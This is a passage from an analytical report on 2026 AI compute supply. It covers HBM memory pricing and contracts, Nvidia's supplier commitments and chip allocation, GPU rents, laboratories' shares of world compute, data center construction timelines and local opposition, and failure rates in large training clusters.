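Even with the new fabs, Micron expects supply to grow by only a little over 20% each year in 2027 and 2028, partly because newer HBM takes more wafers per gigabit. It expects the market to be tighter in both years than in 2026. The new fabs therefore make SK Hynix's forecast plausible through 2028, but they are much weaker evidence about 2029 and 2030, when cleanrooms that memory makers are just starting to build will open.

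### The price reversal and the 2027 contracts

For most of the AI boom, HBM earned more per wafer than ordinary memory, which gave makers a reason to switch production to it. But TrendForce found that 64-gigabyte DDR5 server modules overtook HBM in revenue per wafer in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *Samsung's HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026). Makers had fixed most HBM prices in long contracts, while ordinary memory prices rose every quarter.

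If an HBM wafer holds a third as many gigabits as a wafer of ordinary memory, HBM must sell for three times as much per gigabit to bring in the same revenue. TrendForce puts the average HBM price in 2026 at $1.74 per gigabit, so ordinary memory brings in as much per wafer at $0.58 per gigabit, without the added cost of stacking. Chiam and colleagues concluded in March that customers who wanted more HBM would probably have to pay more than their contracts specified.

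They did so in the next round. In September TrendForce forecast an average price of $3.84 per gigabit for 2027, up 121%, according to 권's article on HBM prices. Samsung reportedly asked for $4 to $5 for HBM4, but the companies haven't published final prices. Samsung and SK Hynix said in October that they had finished negotiating for 2027.

If HBM goes from taking three times the wafer capacity of ordinary memory to four times, each wafer holds a quarter fewer gigabits of HBM, so a 121% rise in price per gigabit raises revenue per wafer by only about 66%. Ordinary memory also kept getting more expensive. SK Hynix's finance chief said the new terms would significantly narrow the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM, according to *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영* (박, 2026).

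Makers haven't simply shifted supply to the products with the highest margins, though. In Micron's latest quarter, its mobile and PC unit had an operating margin of 88%, against 76% for the cloud unit that sells its HBM. But Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* (2026) notes that the mobile and PC unit was the only one to ship less memory than in the previous quarter. Micron may value a five-year contract with a cloud company more than a slightly better margin on phone memory this winter.

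Accelerator buyers can afford the higher price, though it is painful. A Rubin chip carries 288 gigabytes (2,304 gigabits) of HBM, which costs about $4,000 at TrendForce's average price for 2026 and $8,800 at its average price for 2027. The chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars. AI companies can therefore outbid phone makers for memory, but the total number of wafers stays the same until new cleanrooms open.

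### How far memory limits accelerator output

The arithmetic is simple:

accelerators = HBM output ÷ HBM per accelerator

If both terms on the right grow by 50%, the number of accelerators doesn't grow. HBM per accelerator has been rising about this fast. Chiam and colleagues report a 50% increase from Nvidia's Blackwell to Rubin, and the same from AMD's MI350 to its MI400. They expect Rubin Ultra, the next version, to carry about four times as much as Rubin.

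By their figures, HBM demand in 2026 is about 35 billion gigabits, enough for 15 million accelerators with Rubin's 288 gigabytes each. If each accelerator had four times as much memory, the same amount would be enough for fewer than 4 million. Larger packages also contain more computing silicon, so total compute would fall by less than the number of accelerators.

Designers can also use less memory per accelerator. SK Hynix confirmed in October that some customers were considering stacks of 8 layers instead of 12. The company explained that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply and wanted to build more accelerators from a limited amount (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Twelve hundred DRAM dies make 100 stacks of 12 layers or 150 stacks of 8.

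A shorter stack can be just as fast because the number of data connections doesn't depend on the number of layers. But it holds less, so developers have to spread a large model over more accelerators or serve fewer users on each. SK Hynix says the larger capacity of each HBM4E die makes up for much of the loss. According to media reports that Nvidia hasn't confirmed, Nvidia has also lowered its speed target for HBM4, which would let makers sell stacks that missed the old target.

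This is good evidence that memory was limiting at least some designers by late 2026, because a company short only of N3 wafers would gain no extra accelerators by using thinner stacks. It isn't conclusive, because a doubling of prices is also a reason to use less memory, and the explanation comes from the company selling it. Evidence from 2025 supports the same conclusion, since Epoch AI found that four accelerator designers were already using about 90% of all HBM.

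HBM seems to be a less rigid limit than N3 wafers because memory makers can divert wafers from ordinary memory, and designers can change how much HBM each accelerator needs. Chiam and colleagues expected memory to be the next constraint if customers obtained more logic.

### The fear of another glut

Memory makers have good reasons to expand slowly. Different companies' DRAM chips are close substitutes, so prices fall fast when supply exceeds demand. Most of a fab's costs are fixed, so its owner usually keeps producing even when prices are low. When prices are high, every company builds at once, and the new fabs open together two or three years later. SK Hynix made an operating loss of about 7.7 trillion won in 2023, three years before its record profits.

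Fortune (2026) judged that AI had severely distorted this cycle but might not have ended it. Memory makers' main new protection is contract terms that shift part of the risk of a glut to AI companies. Micron's customer agreements used to cover one year and now often cover five, with some running to 2031 or beyond. Many require customers to pay whether or not they take the memory, and the first 26 came with $32 billion in deposits and other financial commitments.

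Long-term contracts still leave memory makers with some risk. Some of Micron's contracts fix volumes but not prices, and SK Hynix's prices move with the market within an agreed range. Nearly half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028 is outside its signed contracts. Requests for twice the available supply may also exaggerate demand, because buyers in a shortage often ask for more than they need. SK Hynix says that the volumes under discussion reflect real purchasing plans, and that it checks customers' finances and the readiness of their supply chains before it invests.

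Shareholders can also discourage memory makers from spending more. Micron's shares fell after it raised its spending forecast, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026). The company spent $27.4 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 and expects to spend about $25 billion in the first half of the next one, with more in the second half. Most of the increase over its earlier plans is for construction, largely to bring forward cleanroom space in late 2028 and after.

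Micron and SK Hynix are both trying to make room to expand without committing to it. Micron is building space that it can equip when customers need it. SK Hynix is bringing forward the building shells at Yongin and at M17, a new fab in Cheongju, but will open the cleanrooms in stages and install tools only as demand requires. Building the shells early saves construction time if demand holds up, and leaving them empty if it doesn't costs much less than leaving chipmaking tools idle.

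## How scarce accelerators are divided among buyers

Buyers want more accelerators than the industry can make, and Nvidia hasn't raised its prices enough to bring demand down to supply. Buyers also compete in other ways, such as ordering years ahead or getting a data center with power ready early. A rich buyer can move up the queue almost at once, but total output rises only when suppliers finish new capacity.

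### A price below what buyers would pay

In August 2026, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, forecast that revenue would grow about 70% in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. Supply limits that figure, according to SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026), and Kress said customers' forecasts "point to our growth doubling next year". If she meant that revenue would double, Nvidia expected to supply about 85% of what customers wanted. Some of that demand may not be real, as with HBM.

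Nvidia is raising prices slowly, although a seller with more buyers than chips would normally raise them until the extra buyers dropped out. It is honouring existing orders at the agreed prices even though its parts now cost more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), and it expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to 71–72% in the quarter ending in January 2027. It plans new prices for fiscal 2028. Moving slowly may make sense because Nvidia's largest customers design rival chips.

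### How TSMC divides its capacity

Chiam and colleagues call TSMC the "kingmaker" among chip designers because it decides who gets N3 wafers. TSMC favours AI chips over phone chips because their larger dies and more complex packaging let it charge more, and because they have driven most of its growth. AI laboratories have also committed to buying compute for several years, so TSMC can be more confident of future orders for AI chips than for phone chips, whose market is flat.

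Among accelerator designers, Nvidia uses the largest share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024. That is about 60% of what TSMC could have packaged that year, assuming capacity rose steadily between the year-end estimates. The same calculation gives Google about 13% in 2025. Both shares are rough because they divide one outside estimate by another.

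### Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments

Nvidia secures its place with suppliers by promising to buy years ahead. Nvidia reported supply-related commitments of $50.3 billion in October 2025. The total reached $119 billion in April 2026, $279 billion in July and $390 billion on October 25. The company attributes most of the last two increases to memory. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* and Tom's Hardware's report on the following quarter show when the purchases fall due:

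| Fiscal year (ends in January) | As of July 26, 2026 | As of October 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | $92 billion | $69 billion |
| 2028 | $87 billion | $203 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | $12 billion | $26 billion |
| Total | $279 billion | $390 billion |

Nvidia's purchase commitments for fiscal 2028 more than doubled in three months and now cover nearly everything it should need that year. Its reported quarters and its forecast for the current one add up to about $424 billion of revenue in fiscal 2027. In November it raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 to 75%, which implies revenue of about $741 billion. At the 72–73% gross margin it expects, producing those goods would cost $200–208 billion. The comparison with commitments is approximate because some purchases will go into stock and production costs include more than bought parts. Still,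 Nvidia seems to have reserved most of its fiscal 2028 supply before the year has begun, and smaller designers have to compete for what remains.

These promises also help suppliers expand, though with a delay. Under an agreement Nvidia announced in November 2026, Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of the substrates under accelerator packages, plans to raise the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Production is due to begin in the second half of 2027, and the added capacity is targeted for the third quarter of 2028. Nvidia has also made packaging agreements worth nearly $3 billion with Amkor and is investing billions more at SPIL, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). Kress has said Nvidia could also prepay suppliers to speed up expansion.

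Nvidia takes on a large risk in return. If demand for AI falls, it may owe suppliers for parts that it can't sell.

### Who gets Nvidia's chips

Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data center products in the quarter to October 2026, 71% more than a year earlier. Other buyers, including neoclouds (specialist companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips), bought $47.5 billion, up 195%. The hyperscalers' share of these sales therefore fell from about 69% to 56%.

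The figures don't prove that Nvidia favours customers that have no chips of their own, though it has an obvious interest in doing so. Hyperscalers also rent machines from neoclouds, so some of the neoclouds' chips end up serving hyperscalers. Hyperscalers also continue to place large orders themselves. In August, Amazon's cloud business agreed to deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs, according to CIO Dive.

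The evidence that buyers with powered data halls get priority is mostly indirect. Nvidia's $32 billion of agreements with neoclouds depend on those companies raising finance and installing the equipment. IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027* reports that the commitments can shrink or lapse if partners miss these conditions. Before expanding, TSMC and SK Hynix also check whether their customers' projects are ready. Suppliers have good reason to do so, since a customer with uninstalled chips is unlikely to order more.

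Nvidia now also helps some buyers get data center space. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations for a campus that the developer SB Energy is building in Ohio. OpenAI will lease about 4.25 gigawatts there for 20 years, and the site will hold only Nvidia equipment, with limited exceptions. The guarantees take effect in phases as buildings become ready, with the first expected in fiscal 2029.

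Nvidia estimates that each generation of hardware at the campus could bring it $150–200 billion in revenue. At its usual margins, the gross profit on one generation would cover the whole guarantee. But if OpenAI stopped paying its rent, Nvidia would have to pay the guarantee, and OpenAI probably wouldn't be buying new hardware.

Some suppliers buy shares in their customers. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Fortune (2025) describes the worry that such "circular" deals overstate true demand. Any overstatement matters less for Nvidia's current sales while chips are sold out, because another buyer would probably have taken the same chips. It matters more for new factories, which suppliers plan partly based on these customers' orders.

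Nvidia gives some buyers more time to pay. Its average wait for payment rose from 45 to 60 days in the July quarter because of longer terms on large agreements with certain creditworthy customers. With demand exceeding supply, Nvidia could presumably insist on immediate payment, so it seems to value long commitments from large customers more than fast payment.

### Rents on older chips

Clouds rent out their machines mainly on multi-year contracts, which leaves little for anyone who wants a small cluster at short notice. In early 2026, Chiam and colleagues asked every neocloud they knew for a small cluster and found that other customers had already taken all the capacity.

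Rents respond to a shortage faster than Nvidia's prices do. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% that year. By November, according to Kress, customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, were paying up to twice their original rate, and rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its introduction (quoted in Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips*, 2026). Kress has an interest in showing that Nvidia's chips hold their value, and "up to twice" describes only the largest increases.

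Even so, any increase in rent is striking for an old chip. Epoch AI says AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If anyone could freely buy the newest chips, the rent on an older one should fall by about 23% a year, to less than half its original level after three years. Rents can rise only if tenants can't get enough newer chips soon enough.

High rents don't show which part of the supply chain is short. Customers rent chips that are already installed and powered, so a shortage of finished data centers would raise rents just as a shortage of wafers would. High rents also explain why cloud providers are so eager for a place in Nvidia's queue, since a provider that buys chips at last year's price and rents them out at this year's keeps the difference.

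### Routes around Nvidia's queue

Anthropic has used three other sources of compute, and they differ greatly in how soon they help.

Google used to keep its TPUs for itself and its cloud tenants, but it then began selling whole systems to outside customers. SemiAnalysis reported in September 2025 that Anthropic wanted at least a million TPUs, and Google and Anthropic confirmed the deal in October. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to take about 3.5 gigawatts more, starting in 2027, through Google and Broadcom, which helps design the chips and supplies them (City AM, *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*). Broadcom has also helped arrange financing, closing a first $35 billion in June for a one-gigawatt Anthropic project (CRN, *Broadcom Q3 Results*).

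Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000 chips, or about 2 million H100-equivalents, twice the computing power of the quarter before. Those shipments equal a tenth of all the AI compute that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Google keeps much of this supply, and its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, can't use any TPU that Google rents to Anthropic.

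Amazon's Trainium is the second source. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Amazon's New Carlisle, Ridgeland and Madison sites. By early June 2026, the three sites together had a little over a million H100-equivalents, though not necessarily all on Trainium. The goal of an April agreement is to bring a gigawatt of Trainium online for Anthropic during 2026.

Google and Amazon can offer these chips only because they started designing them years ago. The chips aren't subject to Nvidia's order backlog, but they still compete with Nvidia's for N3 wafers and HBM.

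Leasing an existing cluster is much faster. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a running SpaceXAI cluster in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than its total compute bill for 2025. If that covered only Colossus 1, it would be about $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour. The true rate is lower because the payment also covers part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

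SpaceXAI's lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic transferred existing compute without adding to the world's supply. By Epoch AI's median estimate, SpaceXAI used roughly 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so Colossus 1 was close to half of its compute at the time. Anthropic got the additional compute within weeks, whereas its 2027 TPUs will take a year or more to provide it. SpaceXAI had to rely on expanding Colossus 2.

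### The laboratories' share of the world's compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together used about 20–30% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. The estimate includes all the compute each laboratory uses, whether owned or rented, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware.

The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's chip count from this figure, using the power needs of Nvidia's systems and an assumed mix of chip generations. As a check, it divides OpenAI's reported $16 billion of cloud spending in 2025 by plausible hourly prices, and gets a similar result. For Anthropic, it relies on less direct evidence, including an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. For xAI, it mostly adds up the two Colossus sites.

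Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) updated the estimates in September with a Monte Carlo model. These are its figures for December 2025:

| Laboratory | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
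| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The share of running AI computing capacity used by OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI depends heavily on how long chips take to start running after they are sold. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and these three companies were using 3.5 million. If the lag is one quarter, about 16 million were running and the companies' share was 22%. If it is two quarters, about 12 million were running and the share was 30%. Adding the Google and Meta laboratories raises the share to 38% with the shorter lag or 51% with the longer one. These figures leave out the machines that cloud companies use to sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which might add as much as 5 percentage points.

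A laboratory's compute is its share of the world's stock multiplied by the size of that stock:

C = s × W

A buyer can use money to increase its share of the world's compute quickly, by outbidding another tenant or leasing a rival's cluster. Spending increases the world's total only as fast as factories and data centers grow. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, so its share must have grown by about a third.

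Laboratories can increase their compute faster than the world total only by taking a larger share of it, which can't continue indefinitely. In an example from Epoch AI, two laboratories together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total each year. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the total.

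## Building a data center and starting the cluster

A buyer who has secured accelerators also needs a data center to run them in, and a large one takes much longer to build than the chips take to make. In the United States, construction usually takes one to two years before the first building opens, and getting land, permits and power can take another one to two years. Construction seems to be getting faster, but local opposition has made it harder to start projects.

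### An ordinary schedule

A data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They track construction sites for SemiAnalysis and start to take a project seriously once it has at least two of three things: control of the land, a defined source of power, and permits.

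Estimates of construction time vary, partly because they count different things. *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) gives a typical build time of 12 to 18 months. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for the shell alone in most US markets, and adds that the wait for power can be much longer. Epoch AI estimates around two years for the whole Abilene campus.

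The table shows a project that roughly fits these figures. The months are illustrative and count from the purchase of the land.

| Stage | Months | What runs alongside it | On the critical path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, permits, power agreement | 0–18 | Equipment orders | Yes |
| Making chillers, transformers and switchgear | 12–27 | Permits, earthworks, shell | Only if they arrive late |
| Earthworks and foundations | 18–22 | Equipment manufacture | Yes |
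| Shell of the first building, up to the roof | 22–31 | Substation, cooling plant | Yes |
| Making the accelerators | 29–33 | Shell, fit-out | Only if they arrive late |
| Cooling and electrical plant | 27–34 | Shell, fit-out | Often |
| Fit-out, racks, network, testing | 31–36 | The next buildings | Yes |
| Remaining buildings | 24–48 | Everything after the first foundations | For the full campus only |

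Chillers remove heat from the cooling water, and switchgear routes electricity around the site and cuts it off when something fails. Most critical equipment takes over a year to arrive, so hyperscalers now order it while still planning the project, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. In the example, the chillers must arrive in month 27. If they take 15 months to make, the company must order them in month 12, before it has all its permits and half a year before it can start digging.

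Testing can start only when the hall, the power and the racks are all ready, so whichever comes last sets the date.

### Epoch AI's build-time study

Epoch AI has tried to measure build times at the largest US sites, using satellite pictures, permits and company statements. It dates three milestones for each site:

- **Construction start:** the first visible land clearing or building work.
- **First operation:** the first sign that the site is drawing power, or a finished building with its cooling and power equipment in place.
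- **1 GW:** the earliest date on which the whole campus has at least a gigawatt of facility power.

GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports build times from just over a year to about 3.6 years, with many of the sites designed to reach full capacity within two years. These times are probably measured from construction start to 1 GW, because the shortest is close to the 12 months that Quartz (2026) gives for Colossus 2, the fastest site. Both the 12-month figure and Epoch's count of five sites reaching a gigawatt in 2026 were projections.

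New Carlisle is slower than that but still quick. By Epoch's figures, its facility power passed a gigawatt between December 2025 and March 2026, 22 to 25 months after land clearing began.

The developer Crusoe planned for Abilene to reach 1.2 gigawatts two years after construction began. Epoch listed 824 megawatts of IT power for the site in November 2026. That equals 989 megawatts of facility power with Epoch's multiplier for hyperscalers, or 1,154 megawatts with its multiplier for most other operators, so whether Abilene had reached the last milestone depends on the multiplier used.

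When it launched its data hub in late 2025, Epoch AI had only forecasts for other sites. It expected Microsoft's Fairwater to open its first phase in March 2026 and be complete by September 2027, and Meta's Hyperion to open its first phase in January 2028.

Unless it has better evidence, Epoch assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, to allow for fit-out, racks and networking. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch assumes the building starts when the equipment appears. The study's dates of first operation therefore can't show how long fit-out takes, because they are mostly based on these assumptions.

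Epoch also estimates power from the visible cooling equipment. Specifications suggest the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice its estimate, depending on fan speed. But its estimates were almost exact in two cases where the cooling capacity was known, and within a factor of 1.5 of other evidence in the other cases it could check.

The timing of the evidence causes smaller errors. High-resolution satellite images are sporadic, and clouds can hide a site from the lower-resolution ones taken every few days. By the time a new permit or image shows that a site has passed 1 gigawatt, the site may already have reached 1.2 or 1.5. Companies also differ in whether they call a site operational when it first draws power or when the computers come online.

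### SynMax's wider sample

Epoch covers a small number of very well-funded projects. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) covers 138 US projects scheduled to open in 2025, with a total capacity of about 9 gigawatts, or 82% of that year's US additions. SynMax checked satellite images every week and timed each project from land clearing to first structure to completion. It found that both the earliest and the median online dates were about five months sooner than older planning models predict.

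The five months is encouraging, but SynMax describes it as the gap between planners' older assumptions and the 2025 results. Some of those assumptions may have been too cautious, so the figure doesn't directly measure how much faster building has become. SynMax left extreme delays out of the medians, along with very fast projects such as Meta's tent-like structures. It doesn't publish the median build time, and it sells the forecasts it urges planners to adopt.

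SynMax also reports that large projects now finish as quickly as small ones, but large campuses made up 94% of the sample. If that is a share of projects, the comparison includes only about eight smaller sites.

Abandoned projects are a bigger problem for anyone using the result to forecast supply. Nearly 600 projects totaling over 30 gigawatts once had 2026 opening dates, but by April SynMax expected only about 200 to open that year, with around 10 gigawatts. Anyone forecasting from press releases can therefore expect about two-thirds of the capacity to miss its date, though the shorter build times are still somewhat reassuring for a company that has already broken ground.

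This difference explains much of a confusing argument about delays in 2026. In February, Axios cited the data firm Sightline Climate in reporting that as many as half of the world's projects due that year could be late. In April, the Financial Times used SynMax's data to report that about 40% of US projects due in 2026 were at risk of slipping by more than three months. The companies denied it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*.

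Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that such counts include many projects that never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. They say Sightline counted about 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States, while the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than that. Over six months, their own forecast for the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% for hyperscalers' own North American sites and by less than 5% for leased ones. They sell their data too, and a stable forecast can still be wrong, but their explanation is persuasive because it fits SynMax's own finding that most of the missing capacity had only been announced.

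Serious projects may face more delays as developers try to build more at once. Goldman Sachs expects only about 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 and about 50% of that planned for 2028 to open on time, according to Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*.

### Workers and cooling equipment

The Abilene site had about 3,000 workers in July 2025. Electricians and pipefitters are especially hard to find because a data center needs so much wiring and cooling pipe. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association, estimates that the US construction industry needs 349,000 more workers in 2026 to meet demand.

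Data center builders can outbid other employers for workers. Townhall's *Critics Said AI Data Centers Don't Create Enough Jobs* (2026) reports that a master electrician in Abilene told CNBC that data centers pay at least triple what he can, and that one company had lost 42 workers in a day. A local homebuilder said that his houses now cost more and take longer to finish. As with memory chips, paying more quickly diverts supply from other customers, but total supply grows slowly, here because electricians need years of training. Meta and the trade association are funding a $115 million academy, according to Under30CEO's *Construction Labor Shortage Deepens as Data Centers Outbid Locals*.

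The other remedy is to do less of the work on site. Factories can assemble power and cooling equipment into modules that a small crew bolts together. Knuhtsen and colleagues say hyperscalers that paid inflated wages and housed workers on site in Abilene are turning to prefabrication for their next projects.

A data center in New Jersey that the developer DataOne was building for the cloud company Nebius fell behind schedule despite prefabrication. DataOne, which had no track record of building data centers in the United States, promised in March 2025 to deliver 25 megawatts by July, 50 by September and 100 by the end of the year. Late deliveries from a few suppliers added two months. The shell went up very quickly, but the mechanical and electrical work took far longer. In mid-December, workers were still installing chillers for the second 25 megawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that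 the first 50 megawatts were complete in January or February 2026, 10 to 11 months after the announcement. They note that this is still very fast by industry standards.

Inexperience may be a common reason developers miss their deadlines. First-time developers are building almost half of the US data center pipeline, according to The Week's *Data centers: A physical drag on the AI boom*. Experienced builders also face late suppliers and bad weather, but they allow for these problems when they promise a date.

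### Permits and local opposition

A permit dispute can delay a data center longer than a shortage of workers. Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico for Oracle, planned to generate its own electricity from gas. In November 2025, its developer applied for two air permits, each for a plant with projected emissions just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter rules. State officials doubted that the plants could stay under the limit. They received about 7,155 public comments, ordered a hearing and postponed their decision from April to July 2026.

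Oracle withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which pollute less but still need gas. A state agency refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators began a full review of the route. Oracle was still promising delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate for first power to 2029. The Week says that state regulators later blocked the pipeline, and that Oracle issued a force majeure notice, which can protect a company that can't meet a contract because of events outside its control.

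Several groups count the projects that local opposition has stopped, and their totals differ a great deal.

| Source of the count | Period | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
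| Relae | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | – | about $130 billion |
| Heatmap | 2026, to the end of September | Cancelled | – | at least $260 billion |

Data Center Watch studies political risk to data center projects. The group's figures cited here are from Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026), Data Center Watch's own *Q1 2026* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives Relae's count of 16 canceled projects, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 by denying them or banning them through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) describes Heatmap's count.

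Heatmap's total for the third quarter is about twice Relae's, so neither is precise. Heatmap thinks its figure is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. But cancellations have clearly risen, from two in 2023 to six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, by Heatmap's count as reported in Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026).

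The dollar figures are a poor measure of lost compute. At Epoch's full cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, $260 billion would pay for about 7 gigawatts, but it would pay for about 22 gigawatts if the announced sums cover construction but not chips. Some of these projects would never have opened anyway, and some developers will build elsewhere.

Governments have also begun to restrict data centers before developers propose them. In July 2026, New York's governor paused state permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more, the first such statewide moratorium, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). By November, more than 500 US counties and municipalities had restricted or banned data centers that year, according to ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026). The governor-elect of Texas, where developers are building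 some of the largest sites, has called for a statewide pause.

Opposition has much less power over projects that are already under way. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data center began weeks after residents voted against it. Knuhtsen and colleagues argued in June that local opponents mostly stop projects without equipment orders or grid agreements, and that moratoriums mostly cover places where little construction was planned. New York's order has since weakened the second claim, but the first still seems right. ABI Research expects the 70 gigawatts it counts as under construction to go ahead largely as planned, and sees the risk in the 276 gigawatts still in planning. Because data centers take one to two years to build, this year's cancellations will mainly reduce the compute that opens in 2028 and later.

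### From delivered racks to a working cluster

When the racks arrive, technicians have to connect each one to power, coolant and the network, and then find the parts that don't work. With 72 GPUs per rack, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has almost 1,400 racks. In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to a separate water loop, which carries it to the cooling plant outside. Workers have to clean the pipes and check them for leaks before switching on the electronics.

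Network faults can be hard to find because a bad cable may slow a connection without breaking it. In most large training runs, each accelerator works on part of a step and then exchanges results with others before starting the next, so one slow connection can delay thousands of accelerators. Engineers usually test single racks, then groups of racks, then the whole cluster, and replace parts or update software at each stage.

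A new rack design can take a long time to become usable for large training runs, as happened with the GB200 racks Nvidia announced in March 2024. In May 2025, the Financial Times reported that suppliers had only recently overcome overheating, leaks, software bugs and faulty connections between chips. That August, SemiAnalysis wrote in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that nobody had yet completed a large training run on the racks, because the software and reliability still needed work. In December, Nvidia said that OpenAI had used GB200 systems, along with older chips, to train GPT-5.2. Customers could use the racks for smaller jobs in the meantime, so the delay was longer for training a leading model than for other work.

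The new racks also disrupted construction. The developer Core Scientific had planned to start handing over halls to the cloud company CoreWeave by mid-2025, including some in Denton, Texas. It blamed later delays on permits, weather and the redesign of the site for GB200. Satellite pictures from late October showed several buildings at Denton with no chillers.

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, may be easier to install. Nvidia said in January 2026 that Rubin's cable-free trays make assembly and servicing up to 18 times faster. That is the manufacturer's best case, and it doesn't cover the pipes and network cables outside the rack. Nvidia took in about $20 billion from Vera Rubin systems in the quarter to October 2026, so it has shipped large numbers of them, but sales don't show how many are running or how reliably.

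### Failures during training

Even a well-tested cluster keeps breaking down because it has so many parts. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours, over 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100s, an earlier generation of hardware. Meta traced about 78% of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The cluster still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training because software handled nearly all the restarts.

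An individual GPU in that run was fairly reliable. If all 16,384 were in use throughout, there was one interruption for every 51,000 GPU-hours, or nearly six years of work by one GPU. If failures are independent, the average time between interruptions is

M = m ÷ N

where m is the 51,000 hours and N is the number of GPUs. A run on 100,000 GPUs with the same failure rate would stop about every 30 minutes.

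To avoid starting again from the beginning, the software regularly saves the state of the model, which engineers call a checkpoint. If saving takes time C, the interval between checkpoints is τ, and a restart takes time R, the share of time lost is roughly

C/τ + (τ/2 + R)/M

The first term is the time spent saving. The second covers the restart and the work lost since the last checkpoint, which averages half an interval. Suppose a save takes 15 seconds and a restart takes five minutes. With the best choice of τ, the cluster loses about 8% of its time if it is interrupted every three hours and about 30% if it is interrupted every 30 minutes.

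A company wouldn't accept a loss that large for long. It can keep spare machines ready, restart training faster, or write software that continues training without the failed part. Newer hardware may also fail less often, though it may fail more often while its design is new. Spare machines reduce the time lost but leave part of the installed compute idle, so a training run gets less than the cluster's full capacity even when nothing fails.

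## Construction speed records from Colossus to Meta's tents

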